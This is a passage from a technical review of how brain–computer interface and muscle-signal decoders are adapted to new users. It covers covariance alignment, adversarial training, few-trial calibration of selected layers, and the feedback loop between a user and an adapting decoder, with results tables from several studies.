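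Under this model, the re-centred trial log(C̄^(−1/2) C C̄^(−1/2)) no longer depends on the person's scaling, so one linear classifier works for everyone who produces the outputs in the same proportions. Before re-centring, the same covariance could correspond to different outputs in two people, which is a conditional shift. Engineers can correct it without labels because people share the same rotation, which rules out swapped electrodes.

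If the proportions differ, a term that depends on them remains and shifts the person's data relative to the classifier. Sleep staging has this problem because people spend different shares of the night in each stage. In the simplest version of the paper's remedy, the computer transforms each covariance into C̄^(−t/2) C C̄^(−t/2) and learns one number t for each person. Setting t = 1 gives full re-centring, and t = 0 leaves the data unchanged, which would have been right for the user who mostly imagined the left hand.

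The computer chooses t by information maximisation, which favours confident predictions on single trials and a varied mix of predictions overall. This adds the assumption that a person's outputs vary, which can lead to a poor choice of t when someone produces one output nearly all the time. On public brain–computer interface and sleep datasets, the method outperformed earlier alignment methods.

### What alignment adds in EEG tests

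Ahmed, Parambil and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer learning for EEG-based BCIs*, compared alignment methods on 18 people who attended to a cross on one side of a screen without moving their eyes. For each person, they trained the decoder on the other 17. Their largest reported gain was 3.44 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 6.36), from a method they call Euclidean alignment. But their version only shifts each person's average signal towards the group's average, without changing the covariance.

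The gain also appeared only at an odd setting, which shifted each person's data by 100 times the difference in averages. Averaging the paper's per-person results gives an accuracy of 70.0% at that setting and 66.6% with ordinary centring, the same as with no alignment. The setting was chosen using the test people's own accuracy, and the paper describes the result as an upper bound. Even then, 11 people improved, six got worse and one stayed the same.

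Correlation alignment, which gives the earlier users' data the new user's covariance, is the closest method in their comparison to true Euclidean alignment. It averaged 67.9%, and its one setting had little effect below a certain value. For most people, a decoder trained on their own labelled data did better than every transfer method, by more than 25 points for five of them. Alignment therefore closed only a small part of the gap on this task.

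*Tailoring deep learning for real-time brain-computer interfaces* (Wimpff, Zerfowski and Yang, 2025) reports a larger test on 133 people from two datasets, Dreyer2023 and Lee2019. Participants imagined moving their left or right hand. The researchers trained a network on everyone except the test person, then compared several ways to adapt it to that person. They either computed R beforehand from the person's earlier calibration trials or estimated it during use from the incoming signal.

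| Adaptation to the new person | Accuracy on Dreyer2023 (79 people) | Accuracy on Lee2019 (54 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 72.4% |
| Euclidean alignment, computed beforehand | 70.0% | 70.5% |
| Euclidean alignment, updated during use | 70.7% | 76.4% |
| Fine-tuning on labelled calibration trials | 70.8% | 71.2% |

Alignment during use helped on both datasets, while alignment beforehand slightly reduced accuracy on Lee2019. The Lee2019 calibration trials were recorded on a different day, in a session without feedback, so they probably came from a different domain than the test trials. Fine-tuning on labels from that session also reduced accuracy. In Dreyer2023, participants saw sham feedback during calibration, and the test runs followed in sequence.

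Riemannian alignment during use gave 70.9% and 76.9%, almost the same as the Euclidean version. On Lee2019, the timing of the data mattered far more than whether the average was Riemannian or Euclidean.

Despite the paper's title, Wimpff and colleagues replayed recorded data, so nobody saw or reacted to their decoder's output. The prompts also determined how often people imagined moving each hand. Someone using the device freely might imagine moving one hand for several minutes, and an R that updates during use would drift towards that hand's covariance. The experiment can't show how much that drift would reduce accuracy.

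### Training a network to hide the person's identity

Euclidean and Riemannian alignment match only averages of covariances. Adversarial training tries to match whole distributions. Engineers train a network to turn the signal into internal features, a classifier to predict the intended output from those features, and another classifier to predict whose signal it is. They train the feature network to minimise

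(error in predicting the output) − β × (error in predicting the person),

where β sets how strongly the network should hide identity. The survey by Li and colleagues describes the usual technique, which reverses the sign of the identity classifier's training signal before it reaches the feature network. Engineers can use earlier users' data alone, or add the new user's unlabelled recordings so that the network learns to hide that person too.

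The method assumes that the features that identify a person are separate from those that carry the intended output. This assumption fails completely in diagnosis, where each person has a single label, because a network that removes everything identifying a person also removes what distinguishes ill people from healthy ones. The assumption also fails when the new user produces outputs in different proportions from earlier users. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved a lower bound on error for this case, so the network must make errors on the earlier users, the new user or both.

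Adversarial training doesn't correct swapped neurons, because the identity classifier is already at chance. Some versions also give the identity classifier the decoder's predicted output, so that it compares only trials with the same prediction. This helps if most of the predictions are right. For a swapped user, it would compare that person's left trials with other people's right trials, which would match perfectly.

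Some researchers do the opposite and train networks to tell people apart. Li and colleagues suggest this can also help a decoder work for new people, because features that clearly represent both identity and the task make it easier for a later classifier to separate the two.

### Matching brains through shared events

Electrodes in or on the brain sit in different places in each person, so covariances can't be compared entry by entry. But activity across many neurons often follows a few shared patterns, which researchers can try to align.

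Canonical correlation analysis aligns two people's recordings of matching events. It finds a weighted sum of one person's channels and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The sums define a shared space where one decoder can train on both people's data.

The method solves the swapped-neuron problem. If electrode 1 in one person and electrode 2 in another both record a "left" neuron, their signals rise and fall together over matching trials, so the analysis pairs them. But randomly matched trials would produce random correlations, so someone must first match left trials with left trials, which requires labels.

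*Shared latent representations of speech production for cross-patient speech decoding* (Spalding, Duraivel and colleagues, 2026) used canonical correlation analysis to align speech recordings across patients. The recordings were made during awake brain surgery, using dense grids of tiny electrodes on the brain's surface. Decoders trained on aligned data from several patients outperformed decoders trained on one patient alone, which the researchers credit to the grids' high resolution and broad coverage. Duke School of Medicine's figure of five minutes of recordings from a new patient comes from this work. Those five minutes probably need labels, because the method has to match speech events between patients.

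When people hear the same recording, its timing can do the matching. Heo, Wisniewska and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Subject Semantic Decoding with Shared-Space Alignment for Generalized Neural Representation Learning*, used recordings from nine people with electrodes implanted for epilepsy treatment. All nine had listened to the same 30-minute podcast. The researchers model person i's recordings as

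X_i ≈ W_i S,

where S is a response that everyone shares, word by word, and W_i relates it to that person's electrodes. For a new person, they keep S and the decoder fixed and compute only W_i, using four fifths of the podcast.

The decoder predicts a numerical representation of each word's meaning in context. On the remaining fifth of the podcast, it scored 0.662 for new people with alignment and 0.553 without it, where chance is 0.5. It scored 0.671 for people whose data had trained it, so alignment removed nearly all of the loss from moving to a new person. Decoding was still weak, since the right word was among the decoder's top ten guesses only 5.1% of the time. The method also depends on everyone hearing the same words in the same order, which isn't possible when users choose their own words.

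### Transfers between monkeys

*Stable Neural Decoding Across Sessions via Task-Conditioned Latent Alignment for Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of removing the labels, using implant recordings from three pairs of monkeys. Both monkeys in each pair did the same task, moving or pushing towards one of eight evenly spaced targets. For each of 2,134 pairs of sessions, the researchers trained a decoder on one monkey's session, mapped the other monkey's session into the same low-dimensional space, and applied the decoder to it unchanged.

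They computed the mapping from 20% of the new session's trials, roughly 30 to 60 trials. Their own method requires the target of each trial and aligns the two monkeys' activity separately for each target. They counted a transfer as a failure if R² was below zero, which means always guessing the average position would have done better.

| Method | Labels from the new monkey | Failures | Median R² |
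|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment separately for each target | Target of each trial | 12.9% | 0.22 |
| Same method, all trials aligned together | None | 74.2% | −0.16 |
| No alignment | None | 87.8% | −0.15 |
| NoMAD (matches how activity evolves over time) | None | 88.9% | −0.70 |
| ADAN (adversarial) | None | 93.1% | −1.68 |
| Aligned FA (rotates the low-dimensional activity) | None | 98.5% | −0.50 |

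The methods in the first two rows differ only in their use of labels, which cut the failure rate from 74.2% to 12.9%. The comparison with the other three methods is less fair, because researchers developed them mainly to keep a decoder working in one individual over time. Even with labels, the median R² of 0.22 is poor.

A simple model explains why unlabelled alignment fails so often here. The neural activity for the eight directions forms a ring. If the ring were perfectly regular and the monkey went to every target equally often, the distribution would look the same after any rotation by a multiple of 45 degrees, with or without a reflection. Matching distributions could then produce any of 16 arrangements. The decoder's R² would be 2cos θ − 1 after a rotation by an angle θ, and −1 after any reflection. Only the correct arrangement and the two rotated 45 degrees from it would give a positive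 R², so the other 13, or 81%, would fail.

The observed 74.2% is close to this, though partly by luck, because the model ignores noise and other differences between the animals. Real rings are also irregular, which gives unlabelled methods some information about the right arrangement.

Alignment without labels also works badly between sessions from the same monkey. Across 1,356 pairs of sessions, the researchers' method failed in 6.8% of cases with labels and 43.0% without, compared with 49.4% for no alignment.

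### Reading the new user's signals as context

Some decoders adapt without changing their weights by taking in a sample of the new data along with the signal to decode. *SPINT* (Le, Fang and colleagues, 2025) is one such decoder for implanted electrodes. A small network uses a few unlabelled trials to compute an identity for each recorded neuron, a list of numbers that summarises how that neuron fires. The decoder adds this identity to the neuron's current activity, then combines all the neurons with an operation that ignores their order, so it can accept any number of neurons in any arrangement.

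During training, the researchers randomly removed a varying share of the neurons so that the decoder wouldn't depend on any particular ones. They tested it on later sessions from the same two monkeys and one person. The table gives the average R².

| Decoder | Data from the new session | Monkey grasping objects | Monkey moving fingers | Person controlling a robotic arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear decoder | None | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
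| CycleGAN (adversarial) | Unlabelled | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| NoMAD | Unlabelled | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| SPINT | Unlabelled | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| NDT2 (pretrained network) | A few labelled trials | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

SPINT was the best unlabelled method on all three datasets. It also beat the labelled method for grasping, but on the other two datasets the labelled method did much better with only a few labels. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-Conditioned Action Policies for Neural Motor Decoding*, got weaker results from SPINT on similar arm and finger data, with R² values of 0.19 and 0.05. They were comparing it with their own method, so they may have tuned it less.

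SPINT assumes that a neuron's firing pattern reveals its role, but this fails in the two-neuron example. If the user moves left and right equally often, the "left" and "right" neurons each fire strongly on half the trials and weakly on the rest. SPINT computes each neuron's identity from that neuron's activity alone, so both would get the same identity. Since the decoder also ignores the order of the neurons, it couldn't tell a left movement from a right one.

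Real neurons differ in more ways, such as how fast they fire at rest and when they respond within a trial. Across sessions from one individual, SPINT can use these traits to match a neuron to a similar one from training. For this to work in a new person, neurons with the same traits would also need to have the same preferred movement, which Le and colleagues didn't test.

Other models that need no weight updates do use labels. In *EEG Decoding in Context*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a frozen general-purpose predictor a set of labelled EEG trials together with the trial to decode. Averaged across ten datasets, their method was more accurate than eleven specialised and fine-tuned EEG models.

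Accuracy depended heavily on how the trials were presented to the predictor. On one two-class dataset, it was 85.1% with raw signals and 95.1% with re-centred covariances. This approach saves computing time and tuning, but it still needs labelled trials, and these must resemble the new user's signals for the predictions to carry over.

### When unlabelled signals are enough

Alignment can meet only one of the two conditions in the impossibility results, a small divergence. The other, a small joint error, depends on whether one decoder can work for both people once their signals are aligned. With EEG, the joint error is probably modest because electrode positions roughly correspond between people, so removing differences in scale and mixing helps. With implants, one decoder often can't work for two monkeys even after their activity looks alike, which fits the 74% to 99% failure rates.

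Engineers need labels to tell whether alignment has worked for a particular user, but a short prompted check is enough. Suppose a two-choice decoder is right 80% of the time if alignment worked and 50% of the time if it didn't. If engineers collect 20 labelled trials from the user and accept the decoder when it gets at least 14 right, they will accept a working decoder 91% of the time and one that performs at chance 6% of the time.

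## Fitting part of the decoder to a few labelled trials

A prompted check can show that unlabelled alignment has failed for a new user, but it doesn't repair the decoder. Engineers repair it by refitting parameters on labelled trials. A few trials can't reliably determine millions of parameters, so engineers often freeze most of the decoder and fit the rest.

### What engineers can change

Suppose a speech decoder has 512 inputs and 41 output classes, like the one the man with ALS uses, as well as 500 units in its last hidden layer and 10 million parameters in total. The options for calibrating it differ greatly in how many parameters they fit.

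| What changes | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|
| User embedding with 16 entries | 16 |
| Gain and offset for each input | 1,024 |
| Rank-4 correction and offset at the input | 4,608 |
| Adapter with 16 units after the last hidden layer | 16,516 |
| Output layer | 20,541 |
| Full affine map at the input | 262,656 |
| Every weight | 10,000,000 |

An affine map replaces the input x with Ax + b, where A is a matrix and b is a list of offsets. Each new channel can be any weighted mixture of the old ones plus an offset, so the map can undo shuffled electrodes, mixed signals and differences in strength. A rank-4 correction restricts the matrix to A = I + UV, where I is the identity matrix, U has four columns and V has four rows. It has far fewer numbers to fit and can correct a few broad patterns of difference, but it can't undo a general shuffle of 512 channels.

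A user embedding is a short list of numbers that the network receives along with every signal. Engineers train the network with a separate list for each earlier user, then fit only the list for the new one. This works if the new user differs from earlier users in the same ways that they differed from one another. An adapter is a small set of user-specific parameters, here a small network between two frozen layers.

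### Matching the change to the cause

Suppose that for every intention, the new user's signal is x = Mz + c, where z is the signal an earlier user would have produced and M is an invertible matrix. The pretrained decoder f₀ gives the right answer for z, so the right decoder for the new user is

f(x) = f₀(M⁻¹(x − c)) = f₀(Ax + b), with A = M⁻¹ and b = −M⁻¹c.

An affine map at the input therefore corrects the whole difference, and everything after it can stay frozen. If the signals match but the new user wants them to do different things, the right decoder is π(f₀(x)), where π relabels the outputs, and only the output layer needs to change.

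Fitting the wrong part of the decoder can fail however many labelled trials there are. Suppose an implant has four electrodes, and in earlier users only electrodes 1 and 2 recorded useful neurons, so the decoder's first layer gives electrodes 3 and 4 a weight of zero. If the new user's useful neurons are beside electrodes 3 and 4, the first layer discards their signals and no output layer can recover them. An input map that moves the signals from electrodes 3 and 4 into positions 1 and 2 fixes this.

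The opposite mistake is to use the input map when what has changed is the meaning of the gestures. If a user wants pinch and swipe to trade the functions they have for everyone else, swapping the two labels at the output is enough. An input map would have to turn every pinch signal into one the decoder classifies as a swipe, and there may be no affine map that does this.

This rule doesn't follow the division between covariate and conditional shift. A wristband worn one electrode further round the arm causes conditional shift, but moving the channels back one position corrects every gesture at once. For the two swapped neurons, swapping the inputs and swapping the outputs work equally well.

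### How many parameters a few trials can support

Choosing the right part also depends on the number of labelled trials. The shrinkage model applies to each parameter separately. If parameter j's best value varies between people with variance τ_j² and each trial has noise variance σ², fitting it from n trials alone beats leaving it at its pretrained value when

n > σ²/τ_j².

The same condition holds for a group of parameters if we replace τ_j² with its average over the group. Engineers should fit the parameters that vary most between people and freeze the others until there are enough trials to fit them too.

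Suppose a decoder has 1,000 parameters and σ² = 1. Ten input parameters each have variance 1 between people, and the other 990 each have variance 0.001. The table gives the total expected squared error. The last column is also for fitting every parameter, but with an equal penalty on each for moving away from its pretrained value, set to the best strength for each n. A low learning rate or early stopping has roughly the same effect as this penalty.

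| Labelled trials | No calibration | Fit the ten input parameters | Fit all 1,000 | Fit all 1,000 with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.99 | 10.99 | 1,000 | 10.87 |
| 10 | 10.99 | 1.99 | 100 | 9.90 |
| 100 | 10.99 | 1.09 | 10 | 5.24 |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 10,000 | 10.99 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With ten trials, fitting only the ten input parameters removes more than four fifths of the error. Fitting all 1,000 parameters without a penalty makes the error much worse. Adding a penalty prevents this but removes only a tenth of the error, because a penalty strong enough to keep the other 990 parameters in place also holds back the ten that need to change. Full fine-tuning matches input-only fitting at about 1,000 trials and does better with more, because input-only fitting never moves the frozen parameters to their best values.

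If engineers choose the wrong parameters and fit ten of the other 990 with ten trials, the error rises to 11.98, which is worse than no calibration. Real networks are more complicated than this model, because changing one layer also changes the best values for the next.

### Two results from image recognition

Similar ideas already existed in machine learning. In 2022, Yoonho Lee, Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced "surgical fine-tuning", which updates one block of a network's layers and freezes the rest. Updating the first block worked best when the new images were corrupted, for example by blur, and updating the last layer worked best when the labels changed.

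In the same year, Ananya Kumar, Percy Liang and colleagues showed how full fine-tuning can damage a pretrained network. Engineers often attach a new output layer with random weights. Its early errors cause large changes in the layers below, which adjust to the training examples, but their response to dissimilar examples changes little. The fine-tuned network can be accurate on data like the training set but less accurate on other data than a network whose lower layers stayed frozen. Kumar and colleagues proposed fitting the output layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network.

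A new user's implant usually needs a new input layer, but the old output layer still works because the phonemes or directions haven't changed. If engineers fine-tune the whole decoder from the start, the shared layers may adapt to meaningless signals from the untrained input layer. Fitting the input layer first should avoid this. Protecting the shared layers matters because calibration trials cover only a few of the things a user will later want to say or do.

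### Speech decoders with a new input layer

Adapting the input makes sense for implanted speech decoders because English speakers share the same phonemes, while every implant records different neurons. *Cross-subject decoding of human neural data for speech Brain Computer Interfaces* describes a single network trained on the two largest speech datasets from microelectrode arrays, one of them from the man with ALS. Each dataset and each recording day has its own affine map into a shared space, and the recurrent layers that follow are the same for everyone.

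The shared network matched or outperformed decoders trained on one person. The researchers adapted it to people outside the training data using only a linear transform or brief fine-tuning. On a separate dataset of inner speech, they trained only the maps for each person and day. That would be difficult if the later layers had learned something specific to one brain, so the result supports adapting the decoder by changing its input.

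But a linear transform can still have many parameters. The full affine map in the table above has 262,656. If a sentence lasts five seconds, 50 sentences provide 12,500 time steps of 20 milliseconds each, and neighbouring steps are far from independent. Fitting such a map from a short calibration requires a good starting point or a regularisation penalty.

Boccato, Olak and Ferrante (2026), in *BrainWhisperer*, address this problem for new recording days. They report that a separate full map for each day works well with many trials but gains less when each day has few. Their decoder instead transforms each input frame x as

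σ([W + AB]x + b_month + b_day),

where σ is a nonlinear function, W is a full matrix that all sessions within 30 days share, and AB is a low-rank correction for one day. This reduces the labels needed for another day with the same person. A new person's electrodes have no such W to start from, so that person's own trials would have to supply it.

Boccato and colleagues also trained on data from other people and other tasks. With the extra data, the word error rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% when the network wrote text directly, and stayed at 5.4% when a separate language model chose the sentence. The phoneme error rate rose from 8.6% to 9.5%. The extra data may therefore have helped the part that writes sentences more than the part that reads neural activity. Every participant was in the training data, so this wasn't a test on a new user.

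*MAS-BIT* (2026) describes a more direct way to reuse one person's decoder for another. The system processes each recording with two encoders, one pretrained on the same participant and one pretrained on the other, each with its own input projection for that participant. The projection into the other person's encoder starts untrained. During training, a measure of how closely that encoder's output matched the sentence audio rose from 0.014 to 0.198 for one participant and from 0.036 to 0.156 for the other. An encoder pretrained on one person can therefore learn to carry information about what another person is saying. But training adapted the whole pathway, so these numbers don't show how much of the gain came from the new projection alone.

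Recordings from electrodes on the brain's surface give similar evidence. *Neural Decoding of Overt Speech from ECoG Using Vision Transformers* (2025) tests a network whose first projection layer is specific to each patient while the rest is shared. Pretraining on another participant raised the correlation between decoded and real speech from 0.529 to 0.564 for one person and helped a second person less. The paper's convolutional network couldn't be pretrained this way because its design differed from patient to patient. Sharing the later layers requires a design in which only the input stage varies with the implant.

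Singh, Thomas and Li (2025), in *Transfer Learning via Distributed Brain Recordings Enables Reliable Speech Decoding*, used stereo-EEG electrodes, which sit in different regions in each patient. They learned a representation shared across patients but gave each patient's model its own starting parameters. The group-derived decoder significantly outperformed decoders trained on one person's data alone. According to ScienceBlog's *Shared Brain Data Aims To Bring Speech Back After Aphasia*, all 25 participants had epilepsy and spoke aloud. The intended users have damaged language areas, so their signals could differ in ways that a group of fluent speakers doesn't cover.

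Research on this problem has continued in 2026. BrainGate's profile *Alisa Levin* describes the Stanford doctoral student's work as reducing the data new users of speech and handwriting interfaces must provide. Levin and colleagues posted *Cross-brain transfer of high-performance intracortical speech and handwriting BCIs* in January, and Fogg and colleagues posted *A generalizable speech neuroprosthesis* in July.

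### One to ten trials of movement

The speech studies mostly compare pooling with no pooling. In *Anchoring Motion, Refining Trajectories*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to use the same few labelled trials. Their decoder, AMRT, reconstructs the path of a hand or cursor in two stages. The early stage predicts velocity from the electrode signals and adds up the velocities to get a rough path. Small velocity errors accumulate in that path, so the late stage corrects it.

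For each test person, the researchers started from a decoder trained on other people and gave it 1, 3, 5 or 10 labelled trials. They then updated either the late stage alone or the early stage followed by the late one. Both versions used the same test trials. The table gives the correlation between the decoded path and the real one, where 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Part updated | No trials | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
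|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping and lifting an object (EEG) | Late stage | 0.837 | 0.822 | 0.838 | 0.841 | 0.849 |
| | Everything | 0.837 | 0.819 | 0.838 | 0.853 | 0.873 |
| Varied arm movements (EEG) | Late stage | 0.427 | 0.400 | 0.440 | 0.457 | 0.476 |
| | Everything | 0.427 | 0.381 | 0.413 | 0.476 | 0.525 |
| Following a circle with a joystick (ECoG) | Late stage | 0.710 | 0.714 | 0.710 | 0.710 | 0.722 |
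| | Everything | 0.710 | 0.579 | 0.653 | 0.633 | 0.679 |

On both EEG datasets, calibrating on a single trial made the decoder slightly worse than not calibrating it, whichever part the researchers updated. Updating everything was better from five trials onward. The simple model predicts this crossover, but at about 1,000 trials. It came much earlier partly because each trial contains a whole movement, with hundreds of time steps, and partly because the researchers fine-tuned at a low learning rate, which works like a penalty.

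Calibration helped most with varied arm movements, where the decoder started out poor. Ten trials raised the correlation by 0.098 with full fine-tuning and by 0.049 when only the late stage was tuned. For grasping and lifting, the largest improvement was 0.036. Shen and colleagues found that a typical path for that task, computed without any brain signal, already matches the real movement well. Some of the improvement there may come from learning how the person tends to move instead of what their signals mean.

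On the joystick dataset, full fine-tuning was worse than no calibration at every number of trials. Updating the late stage made almost no difference, and the gain of 0.012 with ten trials was small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.12. The rule predicts little benefit from updating the late stage because the electrodes sit in different places in each person, which changes the input.

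The experiment didn't test the rule's recommendation to fit only a small input layer. AMRT has no such layer for this dataset. It computes a representation of each electrode from its signal and coordinates, using the same parameters for everyone. Full fine-tuning could therefore adapt to one person's electrodes only by changing the shared network, and ten trials were too few for that.

A second experiment transferred decoders between the datasets. Training on the grasping data and updating only the late stage on the joystick data gave a correlation of −0.05 with a tenth of the available joystick trials and 0.32 with all of them. Full fine-tuning reached 0.73 in both cases, about the same as training from scratch. Freezing the earlier layers evidently hurt performance because they had learned from scalp EEG and lost much of what the late stage needed from electrodes on the brain's surface.

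In the other direction, from the joystick data to the varied arm movements, updating only the late stage worked best. It reached 0.45 with a tenth of the data, compared with 0.34 for full fine-tuning and 0.14 for training from scratch. The sensor had changed here too, so a new sensor doesn't always require a change at the input. The choice depends on whether the frozen layers still pass on the information that the later ones need, as in the example with four electrodes. Engineers can't know this in advance, but they can test it on earlier users.

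### Typing from the wrist

Muscle signals give the clearest case for full fine-tuning. The emg2qwerty benchmark, which Sivakumar and colleagues released in 2024, contains 346 hours of recordings from 108 people typing with a band on each wrist. The baseline decoder, trained on 100 of these people, got 51.8% of characters wrong on the other eight, and 7.0% after fine-tuning on each person's own data.

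*SplashNet* (Hadidi, Chan and colleagues, 2025) improved both numbers without more data. The table lists its changes in order, and each row includes the changes above it.

| Decoder | Characters wrong for a new user | Characters wrong after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| emg2qwerty baseline | 51.8% | 7.0% |
| Six frequency bands instead of 33 | 47.2% | 6.9% |
| Rolling normalisation | 39.2% | 6.6% |
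| Heavy masking during training | 36.4% | 6.5% |
| One shared encoder that processes each hand separately | 36.4% | 5.9% |
| Larger network (SplashNet) | 35.7% | 5.5% |

Rolling normalisation subtracts a running average from each input and divides by a running standard deviation, starting from the first second of the session. It is a simple form of alignment that needs no labels, and it corrects for differences in signal strength, which can be tenfold between people or sessions. Masking hides more than half of the input on average during training, so the network learns to recognise keys from small groups of electrodes. Hadidi and colleagues chose it because two people's signals for the same key rarely match in full, though smaller subsets of those signals often do.

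Normalisation lowered the error for new users by 8 percentage points before fine-tuning but by only 0.3 points after it, because fine-tuning on the labelled trials had already corrected most of the difference in scale. The shared encoder didn't lower the error before fine-tuning but clearly lowered it afterwards. A change that helps at one stage can therefore do little at the other.

The fine-tuning updated every weight, with the same settings as the original training. Full fine-tuning could succeed partly because the benchmark has about 3.2 hours of recordings per person on average, far more than ten short trials. The starting decoder also got half the characters wrong, which left a lot to correct. Kaifosh and Reardon's handwriting decoder, pretrained on more than 6,000 people, started from a much lower error and improved far less when fine-tuned on at most 20 minutes of each person's data.

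When Hadidi and colleagues let the left-hand and right-hand weights diverge during fine-tuning, the number of free parameters nearly doubled, but the error was slightly higher, at 5.7% instead of 5.5% with shared weights. The mapping from muscle to finger is nearly a mirror image between hands, so sharing weights lets data from each hand improve decoding for the other.

These numbers also depend on a language model that corrects the output. Without it, SplashNet got 12.4% of characters wrong after fine-tuning and the baseline got 11.3%. Masking probably made the network ignore detailed patterns that are stable within one person, and the language model compensated. All eight test users were healthy, so the results don't show how well the method works for people with motor impairments.

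*Multi-Subject Pretraining Enables Short-Calibration Personalization for Closed-Corpus Surface EMG Speech Decoding*, the muscle-based speech study of 27 people, found no detectable difference in error between fine-tuning with and without a subject-specific adapter. An adapter's advantage is that engineers can freeze the rest of the network. If they fine-tune the whole network anyway, the adapter adds parameters without saving any labels.

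The same study shows that calibration can look more effective than it is. When the researchers removed the test sentences from the other people's pretraining data, decoding became worse for every held-out person. Some of the apparent quick fit to a new user therefore came from pretraining on the same sentences.

### Deciding when to stop

Full fine-tuning on a few labelled trials usually improves the decoder at first and then makes it worse, as the network begins to fit the noise in those trials. To know when to stop, engineers need labelled trials that the network hasn't trained on, and holding these out of a short calibration leaves even fewer for training.

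*A Silent Speech Decoding System from EEG and EMG* (2025) shows how validation adds to the labelled data that calibration needs. For one new healthy participant, the researchers trained 12 versions of a decoder on 1 to 12 of their sessions, validated on a thirteenth, and tested on two more. The version trained on one session therefore needed two labelled sessions before testing. For a patient, they trained on three sessions a day and validated on the remaining one or two, so validation used between a quarter and two fifths of the labels needed to build the decoder.

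A small validation set also gives an unreliable estimate of error. If a decoder's true error is 20%, its measured error on ten held-out trials has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a collapse in performance but not to choose between two similar stopping points. In the simple model, where the fitting error is proportional to 1/n, holding out a fifth of the trials raises that error by a quarter.

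Kaifosh and Reardon chose the stopping point on the test trials, which hides this harm. Shen and colleagues instead fixed training at 15 passes through the data in advance, whatever the number of trials, without consulting the test person's results. Their table therefore shows what a user could expect, including the harm from training on a single trial.

Engineers can choose a better fixed schedule without using any of the new user's labels. They can treat each earlier user as if new, calibrate on a few of that person's trials, and record which learning rate and number of passes work best for each n. They then use those settings for the new user. The method fails when the new user differs so much from the earlier ones that the decoder needs to change more than the schedule allows.

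Once a device is in daily use, sentences the user has labelled can serve for validation without any extra prompts. The man with ALS communicated 183,060 sentences over nearly two years and labelled 92% of them as at least mostly correct, according to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*. A new user has no such sentences in the first session.

### Four people and twelve pairs

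Most implant studies have too few participants to settle which part of a decoder to change. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* lists early speech studies with six, five, five and four analysed participants. The joystick dataset has four people, and the joint speech decoder was trained on recordings from two.

If all N participants improve with a new method, a two-sided sign test gives p = 2 × (½)^N, which is 0.125 for four people, 0.063 for five and 0.031 for six. A study of five or fewer people therefore can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05 with this test, however large the improvements. Researchers can get smaller p-values by counting trials or sessions instead of people, but those show that the method works for these participants and provide little evidence that it will work for a new person.

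Small groups also make it easy to report a lucky result. In a 2020 study by Makin and colleagues, pretraining on one participant before training on another cut the word error rate by up to 36% for selected pairs, tested on a closed set of sentences that also appeared in training. Four people make twelve ordered pairs, and the best of twelve will look good even if the average pair gains nothing. The average over all pairs would better predict the next patient's gain.

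## When the user adapts to the decoder

Domain adaptation theory treats the new user's distribution P_T as fixed. Recorded trials fit this assumption because they stay the same whichever decoder engineers run on them. But in closed loop, the user sees the cursor drift or the wrong letter appear and does something different next time, so P_T comes to depend on the decoder's parameters. The review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* explains that this feedback engages the brain's own learning mechanisms, which changes the engineering problem.

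### Two learners and one error

Suppose a cursor drifts to the right at 10 millimetres per second when the user wants it to stay still. In each round, the user changes their signals enough to remove a fraction a of the current error e, and the decoder changes its parameters enough to remove a fraction b. Neither allows for the other's correction, so the next error is

(1 − a − b)e.

| Fractions corrected | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
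|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = b = 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a = b = 0.9 | 10 | −8 | 6.4 | −5.1 | 4.1 |
| a = b = 1.1 | 10 | −12 | 14.4 | −17.3 | 20.7 |

With a = b = 0.5, each learner removes half the error, so the error disappears in one round. With a = b = 0.9, their combined correction overshoots, so the drift alternates between left and right while shrinking by a fifth each round. With a = b = 1.1, the overshoot grows by a fifth each round and the user loses control. The error dies out only if a + b is between 0 and 2.

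The trouble comes from the user and the decoder correcting the error at the same time. If they took turns, each round would multiply the error by (1 − a)(1 − b), which is 0.01 when a = b = 1.1.

The model also predicts how much of the adapting the user and the decoder each do. If the error shrinks to zero, the user's corrections add up to a/(a + b) of the original error and the decoder's to b/(a + b), so a user adapts less when the decoder adapts faster. A user with a = 0.2 does 80% of the adapting when b = 0.05, but only 20% when b = 0.8.

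Fast updates also respond more to noise. Suppose the decoder's estimate of the error has random noise with standard deviation 1 in every round. For the same user, the error settles at a standard deviation of 0.8 if b = 0.8 and 0.14 if b = 0.1. But the slower decoder takes nine rounds to reduce the original error to below 5% of its starting size, while the faster one takes a single round.

### Retraining on data that the decoder shaped

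In 2020, Juan Perdomo, Moritz Hardt and colleagues described a general form of this problem, which they called performative prediction. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a borrower will default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. People who adjust to an AI assistant create a similar loop.

Write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. Engineers deploy a model, collect data from D(θ), fit new parameters to those data, deploy again, and so on. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process settles on a single model if

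ε < γ/β.

Here ε is how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. The distance between two datasets is the average distance each point has to travel to turn one into the other. γ is the least curvature of the loss, so the loss rises steeply away from the best parameters when γ is large. β is how much the slope of the loss can change when the data move by one unit. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the final model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 1 or more, retraining can diverge.

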